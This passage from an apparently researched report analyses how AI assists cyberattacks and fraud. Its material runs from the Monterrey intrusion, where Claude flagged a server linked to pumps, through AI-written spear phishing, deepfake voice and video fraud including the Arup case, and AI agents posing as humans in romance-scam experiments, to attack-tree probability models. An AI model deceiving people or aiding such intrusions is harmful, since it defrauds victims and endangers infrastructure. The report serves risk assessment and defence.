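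The total was at most 1.35 million customer-hours, which assumes that every customer lost power for the full six hours. The Braham attack caused no customer-hours of lost power, and apparently neither did the four-day shutdown in Britain, which *The Telegraph* reported had no impact on the wider power supply. The length of a plant's shutdown is therefore a poor guide to how many people notice it. The two industrial cases in which investigators documented AI's role, Monterrey and the Siemens activity, had no reported physical effect.

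Attackers can also choose not to cause harm. US officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has kept hidden access to American infrastructure, potentially for use in a conflict. Stored water and manual controls limited the damage from a stopped pump in Minnesota, but they do not explain why an intruder who could stop a pump has not yet tried. The Siemens activity may be another case of an intruder choosing to hold back, if the agencies are right about its purpose.

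### No new capability, but easier to notice

Dragos concludes from its investigations that current AI models give attackers no new capability specific to industrial systems, but make those systems more visible to attackers who are already inside an office network.

The first statement is about what an attacker can do to the industrial equipment, and the second is about whether the attacker notices the equipment at all. At Monterrey, Claude contributed nothing to the first link that a specialist would have found new. However, a thief who has come for personal records may not know that one server among hundreds leads to the pumps, and Claude pointed out that server without being told to look for it.

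The August warning is consistent with the first conclusion. The agencies describe AI assembling tools from known flaws and public software, which is useful work but not a new kind of attack. Novelty is also a demanding standard, because information familiar to a specialist can be new to an attacker who asks for it. Mueller, a specialist at Nozomi, told Axios that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it. If a model now reads the manuals for them, it gives them some help even though the manuals were already available.

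Help in noticing industrial equipment matters most to ordinary intruders with no industrial background, who are also the least likely to know what to do after getting in. A state-backed group that chose water systems as its target already knows what to look for, and someone scanning the internet for exposed controllers finds the equipment without passing through an office network. The Monterrey attack stopped at the login, so noticing the gateway was not what limited it.

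That could change as models improve. Dragos expects attackers to need less and less industrial knowledge of their own, and evaluators have begun using simulated industrial systems to test how much of that knowledge models can supply. So far, Dragos says, its investigations of real attacks have not found AI that autonomously compromises and disrupts infrastructure.

Dragos sells industrial security, so it has little to gain from telling customers that AI adds no new industrial capability, which makes that judgement somewhat more credible. Its advice calls for more caution, because it argues that prevention alone will become less effective and that operators also need monitoring and detection, which it sells. The five agencies recommend monitoring too, and name Dragos's product among several examples while disclaiming any endorsement. But prevention worked at Monterrey, where the attacker couldn't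 get past the login, and the agencies list patching controllers and taking them off the internet ahead of monitoring.

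## How well does AI deceive people?

An attacker stuck at a login page, as at Monterrey, can try to get an employee to let them in. Researchers have measured how well AI does the simplest version of this, getting someone to click or approve something once. They have begun to study a harder task, keeping up a false identity over time. They have not tested the hardest task, persuading someone with access to knowingly betray their employer.

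### Winning one click

Much of the later work builds on an experiment on spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities by offering a $5 gift card. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, then randomly assigned them to four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click a link. Emails by human experts got 54%, as did emails that AI had researched and written by itself. When a person could correct the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

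The paper concludes that AI performed on par with human experts, but the comparison was uneven. The AI tailored each email to the recipient's projects and interests, while the experts wrote a single email for their whole group. Each group also had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 73%. The finding on cost is firmer. Researching one target and writing the email took about 34 minutes by hand, and the automated tool did both for roughly four cents.

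A year later, two of the researchers worked with Reuters journalists to send 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California (Heiding and Lermen, 2025, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*). Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers and about one click for every 22 emails. Nobody received a human-written email for comparison, so the test can't show how much AI added. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails and got several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual.

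The paper calls these twelve people "compromised", but they had only opened a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently fallen for a real phishing scam but lost no money because the bank declined the transaction.

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested AI-written and human-written phishing emails on roughly 9,000 employees of a public university. The emails appeared to come from inside the university. The AI-written emails were as effective as those written by communications professionals, according to the summary in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026).

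In the best test so far, AI was less effective than a human expert. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on 7,741 university staff. Generic phishing emails got about 4% of recipients to click, whether a person or AI had written them. Emails that AI had personalised from public information got 10%. A senior researcher with phishing expertise, who had the same information and seven minutes per target, got 24% (24 clicks from 99 delivered emails).

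The human writer did much better this time, probably because the human's emails were now personal too and the AI was weaker. Czybik and colleagues used small open models to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial services for secrecy, while Heiding and colleagues had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model at the time. Both teams used models from 2024 or early 2025, so the human advantage may have shrunk since.

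More information about a target did not make the AI's emails more effective. People with little public information about them clicked 12.7% of the time, and those with the most clicked significantly less often. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles and dropped the concrete details. People with large public profiles may also be more wary.

Details in a phishing email have to be right as well as specific. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written emails that they knew were simulated phishing. Each added level of workplace detail raised the odds of a worker choosing "open the link" by 28%, but wrong or out-of-place details made workers suspicious. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 participants rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than real spear-phishing emails. Both studies measured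 stated intentions or opinions, which can differ a good deal from what people do.

### Telling fake voices and faces from real ones

People are moderately good at recognising a synthetic voice. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 participants judged whether recordings were real or fake. Their median accuracy was about 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Self-rated IT experts reached 72%. Participants did worse on real speech than on most kinds of fake speech, so part of their success at catching fakes came from a general tendency to judge recordings fake. A company whose staff did the same would lose time on genuine calls.

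Video gives similar results. Participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) mistook more than a quarter of the deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice) for genuine clips, and about 12% of the genuine clips for deepfakes. They spent longer on the clips they got wrong than on those they got right.

These figures could overstate or understate how often a fake would deceive an employee. The participants were looking for fakes, unlike an employee on a routine call. But an employee may know the colleague's voice, and can ask a question or hang up and call back.

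A recorded clip allows none of this, and the newest experiments still use prepared material. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) showed 110 people 40 recorded clips, and *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) tested 524 people on still images of faces. None of these studies measures how often a fake face deceives someone in a live, two-way video call.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested live voice more directly. ("Vishing" is phishing by voice.) An AI system telephoned participants, who did not know that the caller was a machine, and tried to get sensitive information out of them. The researchers divided the participants into four groups and gave each group more warning than the last about revealing data to strangers. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of synthetic voices in phone scams, reports that the 2024 system extracted information "at substantial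 rates". However, the 2024 researchers had supplied the sensitive information themselves for ethical reasons, so participants lost nothing by giving it away.

### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee of the British engineering firm Arup sent about HK$200 million (US$26 million) to fraudsters after a video meeting with fake colleagues. The fraud began with an email to the Hong Kong office about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected phishing at first. According to the University of Hong Kong notice *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), the doubts went away once the people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues the employee knew.

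The technology was less impressive than the result, because the meeting was prerecorded. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024, explains that the fraudsters made the recording from public video and audio, ended the meeting on a pretext, and sent the payment instructions by instant message. It says there was "actually no interaction", although the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025) describes the employee as talking to deepfakes. The fraudsters also used email and one-to-one video calls to seem more credible, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*.

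An unexpected question might have exposed the recording, and Hong Kong police now advise people to ask one. But a police inspector told The Standard that subordinates tend not to interrupt their supervisors, and that fraudsters exploit this by acting rushed and leaving early.

The fraud had to get past the employee's suspicion, then Arup's rules for approving payments and any checks the banks made on 15 transfers to five accounts within a week. The video overcame the employee's suspicion. It is less clear how the transfers passed the other checks, because neither the government's reply nor the World Economic Forum's interview with Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, mentions a second approver or a query from a bank. Greig said that nobody had compromised the firm's systems and called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering".

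According to the design magazine Dezeen, the employee learned that it was a scam after raising the matter with headquarters, but by then the money had been sent. This ordinary check would probably have prevented the loss if the employee had made it before the first transfer.

The Arup fraud also required five local bank accounts, which a fake video of a finance chief could not provide. But AI can help fraudsters pass identity checks. In 2023 Hong Kong police arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and face-swapping software to get online loans. That case, Arup's and one from May 2024 were the only three deepfake frauds the police had recorded by the end of that month. The other two involved HK$200,000 and nearly HK$4 million, so Arup's loss was about 50 times the next largest and a poor guide to the typical case.

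### Keeping up a false identity

The false identities at Arup had to last about a week, mostly through messages that gave instructions. Befriending someone takes more conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which scammers befriend people by text for weeks or months and then steer them into fake investments.

In one experiment, 22 volunteers from a university community and its networks texted with two partners for seven days. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. Some briefly doubted that it was human.

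That is good evidence that an AI agent can pass as a person by text for a week, but much weaker evidence that AI beats a professional scammer. In a sample of 22, the percentages correspond to ten people and four, a difference of six. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and may be working under threat.

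The team also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, from trafficked workers to managers. All 34 of those interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages. Scammers also routinely made brief video calls with a swapped face, but the success rate of these live fakes is still unknown.

No interviewee described AI running the whole friendship alone. Operations used people mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models. The operations also kept the final stage, getting the money, for senior human specialists.

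False identities that last for months are therefore documented only where people do much of the work, as in the North Korean remote-worker scheme.

### Persuading someone to betray an employer

The 46% in the app experiment is not an estimate of how many employees an AI could persuade to knowingly let an outsider into their company's systems. A volunteer risks almost nothing by installing an app for a new friend, while an employee who gives an outsider access risks dismissal and prosecution, and can report the approach instead.

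None of the experiments above includes a request of this kind. Including one ethically would be hard, because researchers would have to tempt real staff into misconduct, and a role-play would remove the risk that makes people refuse.

The indirect evidence is thin. Criminals recruited Coinbase support staff with bribes and no known help from AI. Scam operations give the decisive request to their most skilled people, which suggests they consider it harder than the friendly conversation before it, but they may only be protecting weeks of work from a careless mistake. AI could plausibly help a recruiter find and befriend a resentful employee through patient, attentive conversation, even if a person then makes the offer.

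Attackers can often avoid the problem. The Arup employee never agreed to betray anyone, because the request looked like an instruction from the boss. If a false story can make the harmful act look like normal work, the attacker only has to obtain one approval, which AI has already done.

### What the official loss figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), compiled by its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints the centre received in 2025 and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. This was the first year with such a count, so a trend can't be measured yet.

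Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses. The category closest to the Arup case is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers to redirect payments. AI-related cases made up 135 of its 24,768 complaints and $30 million of its $3 billion in losses. One American case the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled that $30 million.

The FBI applies the label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Victims who never suspected AI will not mention it, and the FBI says that many do not realise how far AI may be involved. Victims can also suspect AI wrongly, and a complaint about a fake "AI trading" product could qualify even if people wrote every message. The loss figure is the total lost in these complaints, including any money the criminals could have stolen without AI.

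Dollar losses are a particularly poor measure for attack chains. AI-related employment fraud cost victims less than $13 million, but the FBI says applicants who fake their voices in job interviews generally seem to want access to private computer networks.

### From a click to an attack

A click is often not enough to compromise a computer. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* points out that security tools check links and block automatic downloads, so the attacker usually needs the person to do something else, such as type a password into a fake page. Czybik and colleagues counted only clicks. They also arranged for their emails to bypass the spam filter, but this probably made little difference, because the university's filters flagged only one when they tested 3,949 of their emails.

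Warnings seem to help against generic phishing. Staff in that experiment received training material a week before the first emails arrived. Their click rate on generic phishing was about 4%, compared with 5 to 7% in the university's 2024 exercises, although holidays and inactive accounts may explain some of the drop. Their click rate on the personalised AI emails was still 10%.

Most of these participants were university staff, students or paid volunteers, so we can't tell from these samples whether control-room operators or bank clerks would be more or less careful. Click rates for personalised AI emails ranged from 10% to 54% depending on the setting. The differences between groups within one experiment are more reliable than these rates.

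Low rates can be enough for an attacker who needs only one success among many tries. In the Czybik experiment, the human expert got about two clicks per hour of work. The AI got about eight per hour on one graphics card, at less than three cents per email, and an attacker can rent more cards. AI is therefore the better tool when any employee's account will do, despite its lower success rate. An expert is the better choice for deceiving one particular engineer, because seven minutes of the expert's time more than doubles the chance of success, so in that case AI mainly helps attackers who have no such expert.

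Sending thousands of emails also gives thousands of people the chance to report the attack. Personalisation may make them less likely to do so. Among the workers in *Engineered Persuasion* who did not intend to click, those who saw more personalised emails were less likely to report them and more likely just to delete them, which would leave the security team unaware of the attack.

BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the Czybik study's researchers work, recommends that organisations assume personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, and strengthen containment accordingly. In an industrial company, a compromised account usually gives an attacker access only to the office network.

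## How much does one better link change the chain?

When AI helps an attacker get an employee's password, one link in the chain becomes easier and the others stay as hard as before. Simple arithmetic shows how much closer this brings the attacker to the goal. The examples below use invented probabilities, times and costs, and don't describe any real attack.

### Multiplying the links

Suppose an attack has five links, and the first works in 30 attempts out of 100. If the second works half the time, 15 of the 100 attempts get past both, a chance of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. This assumes the links are independent, meaning that attackers who succeed at the first are no more or less likely than others to succeed at the second.

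Suppose the remaining three links work with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.006, or six in 1,000. If AI raises the first link's probability from 0.3 to 0.9, that chance rises to 0.018. The attack is then three times as likely to succeed, but it still fails 982 times in 1,000.

A link's probability of working, p, cannot exceed 1, so improving that link multiplies the chance of the whole attack succeeding by at most 1/p. This limit is higher for links that are less likely to work. It is about 3.3 for the first link (p = 0.3) and 5 for the last (p = 0.2).

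| Change to the chain | Chance of success | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 1 |
| First link rises from 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.018 | 3 times |
| First link becomes certain | 0.020 | 3.3 times |
| Last link becomes certain | 0.030 | 5 times |
| Every link becomes 1.5 times as likely to work | 0.046 | 7.6 times |

Modest help at every link aids an attack more than perfect help at any one link. A model that is fairly useful throughout an attack could therefore matter more than one that is excellent at deception but no help with anything else.

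The other links cancel out of the comparison, so an analyst who is badly wrong about the last four can still be right that the attack became three times as likely. But that analyst won't know whether the chance is now 18 in 1,000 or 180 in 1,000, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable usually requires that figure.

The cap is reassuring only when attackers could already manage the link fairly often. Suppose a group succeeds at two links with probability 0.9 each, but at a third with probability only 0.01. Its chance of completing the whole chain is 0.0081. If AI raises the probability for the third link, the bottleneck, to 0.9, that chance rises to 0.73, or 90 times higher.

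The cap also depends on what counts as success at the link. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, about 4% of university staff clicked on generic phishing emails. If an attacker must deceive one particular person, better emails could therefore raise the chance of success by up to a factor of 25. But if a click from any employee is enough, sending 100 generic emails already gives about a 98% chance of success, assuming that recipients decide independently, so better emails can add almost nothing at that link.

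### Adding up the time

The times of the steps add instead of multiplying, but the result is similar. If an attack takes 100 days, 20 of them spent on deception, and AI cuts the deception to one day, the attack takes 81 days. Making that step 20 times faster makes the whole attack only 1.23 times faster. Even instant deception would leave 80 days. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law.

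The same limit applies to the faster tool development that Dragos reported at Monterrey, which was only one part of that attack.

Saving 19 days on the deception does not make the attack finish sooner if the deception runs alongside a longer job, such as waiting for equipment.

The 19 days saved may also matter much more. If the other 80 days are mostly waiting, and the main limit is the time of the person doing the deception, that person could start about 18 attacks a year at 20 days of work each, or 365 at one day each. Each attack would still take 81 days to finish, but there would be 20 times as many.

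### More attempts and other routes

The average number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If each attempt has a 0.006 chance of success, 100 attempts produce 0.6 successes on average and 1,000 produce six. The chance of at least one success rises from 45% to more than 99%. AI that makes attempts ten times as common without improving them can therefore do more damage than AI that triples each attempt's chance of success.

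*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a formula for expected harm, which multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. AI's contribution is the total with AI minus the total without it, so the formula includes the extra harm whichever of the three numbers AI changes. All three may matter in practice, since no single factor dominated the uplift in the nine cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

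Increasing the number of attempts also has limited benefit. Suppose a criminal group has enough skilled people to follow up 30 compromised accounts a year, and 100 attempts at the first link already supply 30. If AI lets the group make 1,000 attempts, it gets 300 accounts but can still follow up only 30. It benefits from choosing the most promising accounts, but the gain is far less than tenfold. As with mass phishing, more attempts also give defenders more chances to detect the attacks, and a method works less often once defenders have blocked it.

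AI can also raise the chance of success by opening a second route. In the five-link example, the first four links together work with probability 0.03. Suppose AI gives the attacker another way to reach the same point, with a 0.2 probability of working. If the attacker tries both routes and they fail independently, at least one works with probability 1 − (0.97 × 0.8) = 0.224. The last link, which works with probability 0.2, still has to succeed, so the whole attack now works with probability 0.224 × 0.2, or about 0.045.

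That is more than seven times the original figure, whereas perfecting the first link could have multiplied it by only 3.3. The new route avoids the second, third and fourth links, so their difficulty no longer protects the target. The last link still protects it, and while that link remains at 0.2, no improvement elsewhere can raise the overall figure above 0.2.

An attacker can also move people to a harder link once AI has taken over the easier one. If AI raises the first link to 0.9, and the staff who used to write deceptive messages raise the last link from 0.2 to 0.3, the total is 0.027, or 4.5 times the original. This exceeds the cap of 3.3 because that cap applies only when everything except the first link stays the same.

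### When success at one link predicts success at the next

Success at one link is often correlated with success at others, because the same people work on several of them. Suppose 10% of attackers are skilled and succeed at each of five links with probability 0.9, while the other 90% succeed at each with probability 0.1. Averaged over all attackers, each link succeeds 18% of the time.

Raising the average success rate of 0.18 to the fifth power gives about 0.0002, or one success in 5,000 attempts. The true figure is about 300 times higher, at about 0.059, or one in 17. Almost all of these successes come from skilled attackers, who make up a tenth of all attackers and complete the chain 59% of the time.

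Multiplication still works if each number is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of passing a link among attackers who have passed all the earlier ones. Most of the unskilled attackers drop out early, so the chance rises along the chain:

| Link | Share of skilled attackers among those who reach it | Chance of passing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.82 |
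| 4 | 99% | 0.89 |
| 5 | Over 99% | 0.90 |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives the correct answer, 0.059. Anterola and colleagues define their link probabilities conditionally in the same way, but acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages.

Correlation makes the whole attack more likely than an estimate based on the averages, but in this example it also makes improving a single link less useful. If AI made the first link certain for everyone, the probability of the whole attack would rise only from 0.059 to 0.066, because skilled attackers hardly need the help and unskilled ones would still fail at later links. AI that made another 10% of attackers skilled at every link would double that probability.

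The opposite can happen when attackers have different strengths. Take a chain with two links, deception and technical work. Half of the groups succeed at deception with probability 0.9 and at the technical work with probability 0.1, and the other half have these numbers reversed. Every group has a 0.09 chance of completing the attack. If AI makes deception certain to succeed for all of them, the chance of completing the attack rises to 0.9 for the technically strong groups and 0.1 for the others. The average is then 0.5, more than five times the original. An estimate based on the average deception rate of 0.5 would have predicted at most a doubling.

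The cap is therefore set by how often the link works for attackers who can do everything else. Anthropic's account of the North Korean workers resembles the second example. The scheme had facilitators and ways to move money but, by that account, too few trained people until AI made up for the lack of training. If the workers were already skilled, as many are according to the governments' alert, the same help made much less difference.

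Defences can also fail together. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the nuclear plant at Browns Ferry, Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. A calculation that treated the systems as independent would have put the probability of this close to zero.

### Attack trees

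The second-route example was no longer a simple chain, because the attacker had a choice. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) proposed a general way to draw such choices. The attacker's goal is at the top of the tree, and the ways of achieving it branch out below. The attacker needs only one branch at an OR node but every branch at an AND node. A plain attack chain is a tree with a single AND node.

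Schneier's example is opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be badly installed so that it opens easily later. These are alternatives, so they meet at an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires the thief to listen to a conversation and get the owner to mention the combination during it. Both steps are necessary, so they meet at an AND node.

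An analyst assigns values to the lowest steps and works upwards. For probabilities, the analyst multiplies the branches' values at an AND node and uses the calculation for the second route above at an OR node. For costs, the analyst adds the branches' values at an AND node and takes the lowest at an OR node.

In the cost version, AI can improve a link for a long time without any visible effect. Suppose one route to a goal costs 50 units, of which deception accounts for 40, and another costs 30, so attackers take the second. If AI cuts the cost of deception to 25, the first route costs 35 and sensible attackers still take the second. If AI cuts it to 5, the first route costs 15, so they switch, and the cost of reaching the goal falls by half, from 30 to 15. Counting attacks that used AI deception would have given no warning before the switch.

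The same logic limits what defenders gain. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person better and the price of a bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest attack still costs only $60,000, because the thief would switch to threats. Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email, and found that a longer encryption key made little difference, because attackers had easier ways to read the messages than breaking the encryption.

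Different attackers need different attack trees. An organised criminal may accept the risk of prison and have money for bribes, while a bored student usually can't afford bribes and doesn't want to break the law. AI that halves the price of a technical step may change nothing for the criminal, who could already afford it, but make the whole route affordable for the student. The tree's values also change as attacks get easier. Its creator may have missed a branch too, so Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else to extend, over several months if necessary.

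### How people misjudge chains

Few of the numbers in a real tree come from data, so people have to estimate the rest. People often overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. They judged the series largely by the probability of the individual events, so they overestimated the chance that all of them would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

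*Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes bets of this kind with marbles. People could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet had a 0.48 chance of winning and the single draw had a 0.50 chance. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was only 10% red, which had a 0.52 chance.

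Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring. People start from the number in front of them, such as 90%, and don't adjust it far enough.

The differences in those bets are small, but people's numerical estimates can be further off. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, showed 29 students marbles drawn from five boxes, then asked for the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once. The students overestimated this by 0.18 on average. After twice as much practice, they ranked the combinations more accurately, but the average overestimate was still 0.17. In a second experiment, reminding people of the separate probabilities reduced the error.

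Most of the students seemed to average the two probabilities, giving extra weight to the lower one, instead of multiplying them. For two links at 0.5 and 0.8, multiplying gives 0.40, while an average with 80% of the weight on the lower number gives 0.56. The gap would probably grow with the number of links. In the first example, the simple average of the five links is 0.38, more than 60 times the true chance of 0.006. Someone who reads a vivid account of a five-step attack and finds each step fairly plausible could make a similar error.

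The same habit makes people underestimate the risk to a target with many possible ways in, because only one has to work. An intuitive estimate for a whole attack tree will therefore be too high if long chains matter more, and too low if many alternatives do.

People also give too little weight to branches that are missing from the tree. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named causes and a category for all other problems. When asked to divide 100 failures among the categories, people assigned 7.8% to "other".

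A different group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief. If they had noticed what was missing, they should have raised "other" to 46.8%, but they put it at 14.0%. When the battery, fuel and engine branches were missing instead, "other" should have been 61.1% but was 22.7%. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did only somewhat better, giving "other" 21.5% when it should have been 44.1%. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

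This matters for AI because a route that AI has only just made practical is easy to leave out. Analysts know their lists are incomplete, but they find it hard to justify a number for the missing routes. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a term for unmodelled routes is important, but set it to zero for simplicity.

### The multiple-stage fallacy and its critics

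Multiplying the probabilities of every step avoids averaging them, but it can produce an estimate that is far too low. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* cites the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave each a probability of 50%. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 74%.

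Yudkowsky blames three mistakes for such underestimates. One is that people use the wrong probabilities for later stages because they don't imagine how much success in the earlier stages would change their view. A candidate who has already won four contests is probably stronger than anyone thought, just as an attacker who has passed two links in the correlated example is probably skilled.

People also forget that a stage may be avoidable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on the argument, points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth.

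People also prefer middling probabilities. Someone who never gives a link more than 0.8 can't give a ten-link chain more than 0.11, whatever the evidence. Splitting a link into parts can also make the estimate too low. If a step works half the time, but an analyst divides it into five parts and gives each part 0.7, the estimate for the step falls to 0.17. Yudkowsky warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. An AI developer who wants to show that a model adds little risk would have the same temptation.

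Yudkowsky concludes that people should not use this style of reasoning, and gives an estimate by Jeff Kaufman as a particularly bad example. Kaufman had multiplied the probabilities of many stages to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that the estimate already used conditional probabilities, that there was no significant alternative route, and that any motive would have favored a higher estimate, since Kaufman had wanted cryonics to work.

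Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine early successes and update far enough on them, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But Kaufman defended the method in general because it makes people think through the steps. Businesses use it successfully to estimate how many visitors will pass through each stage and become customers, which Kaufman says works much better than guessing the overall rate. In the discussion of a Facebook post by Kaufman, a former participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time.

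The critics have the stronger general argument. One surprising nomination can't discredit a method, and Arbital acknowledges that a low estimate may have been reasonable in August 2015. But Yudkowsky's three mistakes are harder to detect in a threat model than in a sales forecast, because businesses can check their estimates for each stage against thousands of customers, while analysts of rare attacks have few completed cases.

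One way to check the product of the step estimates is to compare it with a test of the whole sequence. Anterola and colleagues draw on tests in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a cyber range that simulates a corporate network. Such a test measures progress through the whole sequence without estimating each step and multiplying. But it gives the AI a fixed way into the network, which leaves out the uncertainty of getting in, and they caution that it does not directly estimate how often real cybercrime succeeds.

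## How can threat models cover digital, human and physical steps?

Multiplying the links of a chain gives a sensible answer only if the threat model includes every link, and many leave some out. Computer security frameworks concentrate on what happens inside computers. ATT&CK, for example, covers deceived users in detail but has little on bribed employees or people who walk into a building. The flyingpenguin blog post *Admitting the Elephantine Void Between Kinetic and Cyber Threats* criticizes the framework for excluding physical acts, which leaves only one technique for getting in with hardware.

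Gordon and Wyss (2005) wrote in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* that analysts had assessed cyber and physical security separately. Their methods therefore missed attacks that combined the two, such as one in which hackers disable a sensor before intruders arrive.

This division causes the most trouble in modelling insiders, because they can use any mix of digital, human and physical steps. In *Portunes*, Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel cite a US government study of insider attacks, 87% of which required no technical knowledge and 26% of which involved physical means or another employee's account. Yet the formal models available at the time assumed that insiders acted only through computers.

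### Rooms, people and data in one graph

Portunes, a model developed at the University of Twente, combines physical, human and digital elements in one graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines. The nodes form three layers. The spatial layer contains rooms, corridors and lifts, the object layer contains people, computers and keys, and the digital layer contains data. A line between two rooms means they adjoin. Any other line means one thing contains another, as when a room contains a server and the server contains a file.

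A few rules keep the graph realistic. An object can be in only one place at a time, a laptop can't contain a room, and a file can't contain a laptop. People can move only to a neighbouring room, while data can go anywhere.

Each node also has a policy, which determines what others may do to it. The policy can depend on who they are, where they are and what they carry. A door might open for anyone with the key, or only for one person who has the key and the right fingerprint. A person's policy represents trust, such as whether an employee will accept an object or a task from a colleague.

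A program then searches for sequences of permitted actions that end in something the organisation wants to prevent. In Dimkov and colleagues' example, sensitive data sit on a server in a restricted room, and nobody can reach them from elsewhere on the network. But an employee who can enter the room trusts the insider enough to accept office supplies. The program finds a route through that employee, who carries the insider's device into the room without knowing what it does.

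Each policy in this example looks reasonable alone. In an earlier description of the model, Dimkov and colleagues point out that an insider who knows the policies may be able to defeat their purpose without breaking any of them. An auditor who checks the doors, the network and the staff training separately could pass all three and miss the route.

The North Korean remote-work scheme shows what human and physical layers add to a threat model. A model of the employer's network alone would show an employee's laptop logging in from Ohio, where it's supposed to be. The model would also have to include the house where the laptop is kept and the people involved to show that the employee isn't there.

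An analyst could represent AI deception in such a graph by changing one policy. For example, if a person accepts tasks only from a known colleague, and AI can imitate that colleague convincingly, the analyst can add the imitator to the people this person trusts and rerun the search to look for new routes. If there are none, even a perfect imitation doesn't complete an attack.

The policies are all yes-or-no, though, so the search finds possible routes without estimating how often each would work. The European research project TREsPASS, which Twente coordinated from 2012 to 2016, tried to add such estimates. Its researchers mapped an organisation's buildings, people, devices and data, derived attack trees from the map, and estimated cost, time and likelihood for different attackers. These estimates can be used to rank the routes, but the ranking is only as good as the estimate of how readily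 a particular employee would trust a stranger.

### Detecting an intruder in time

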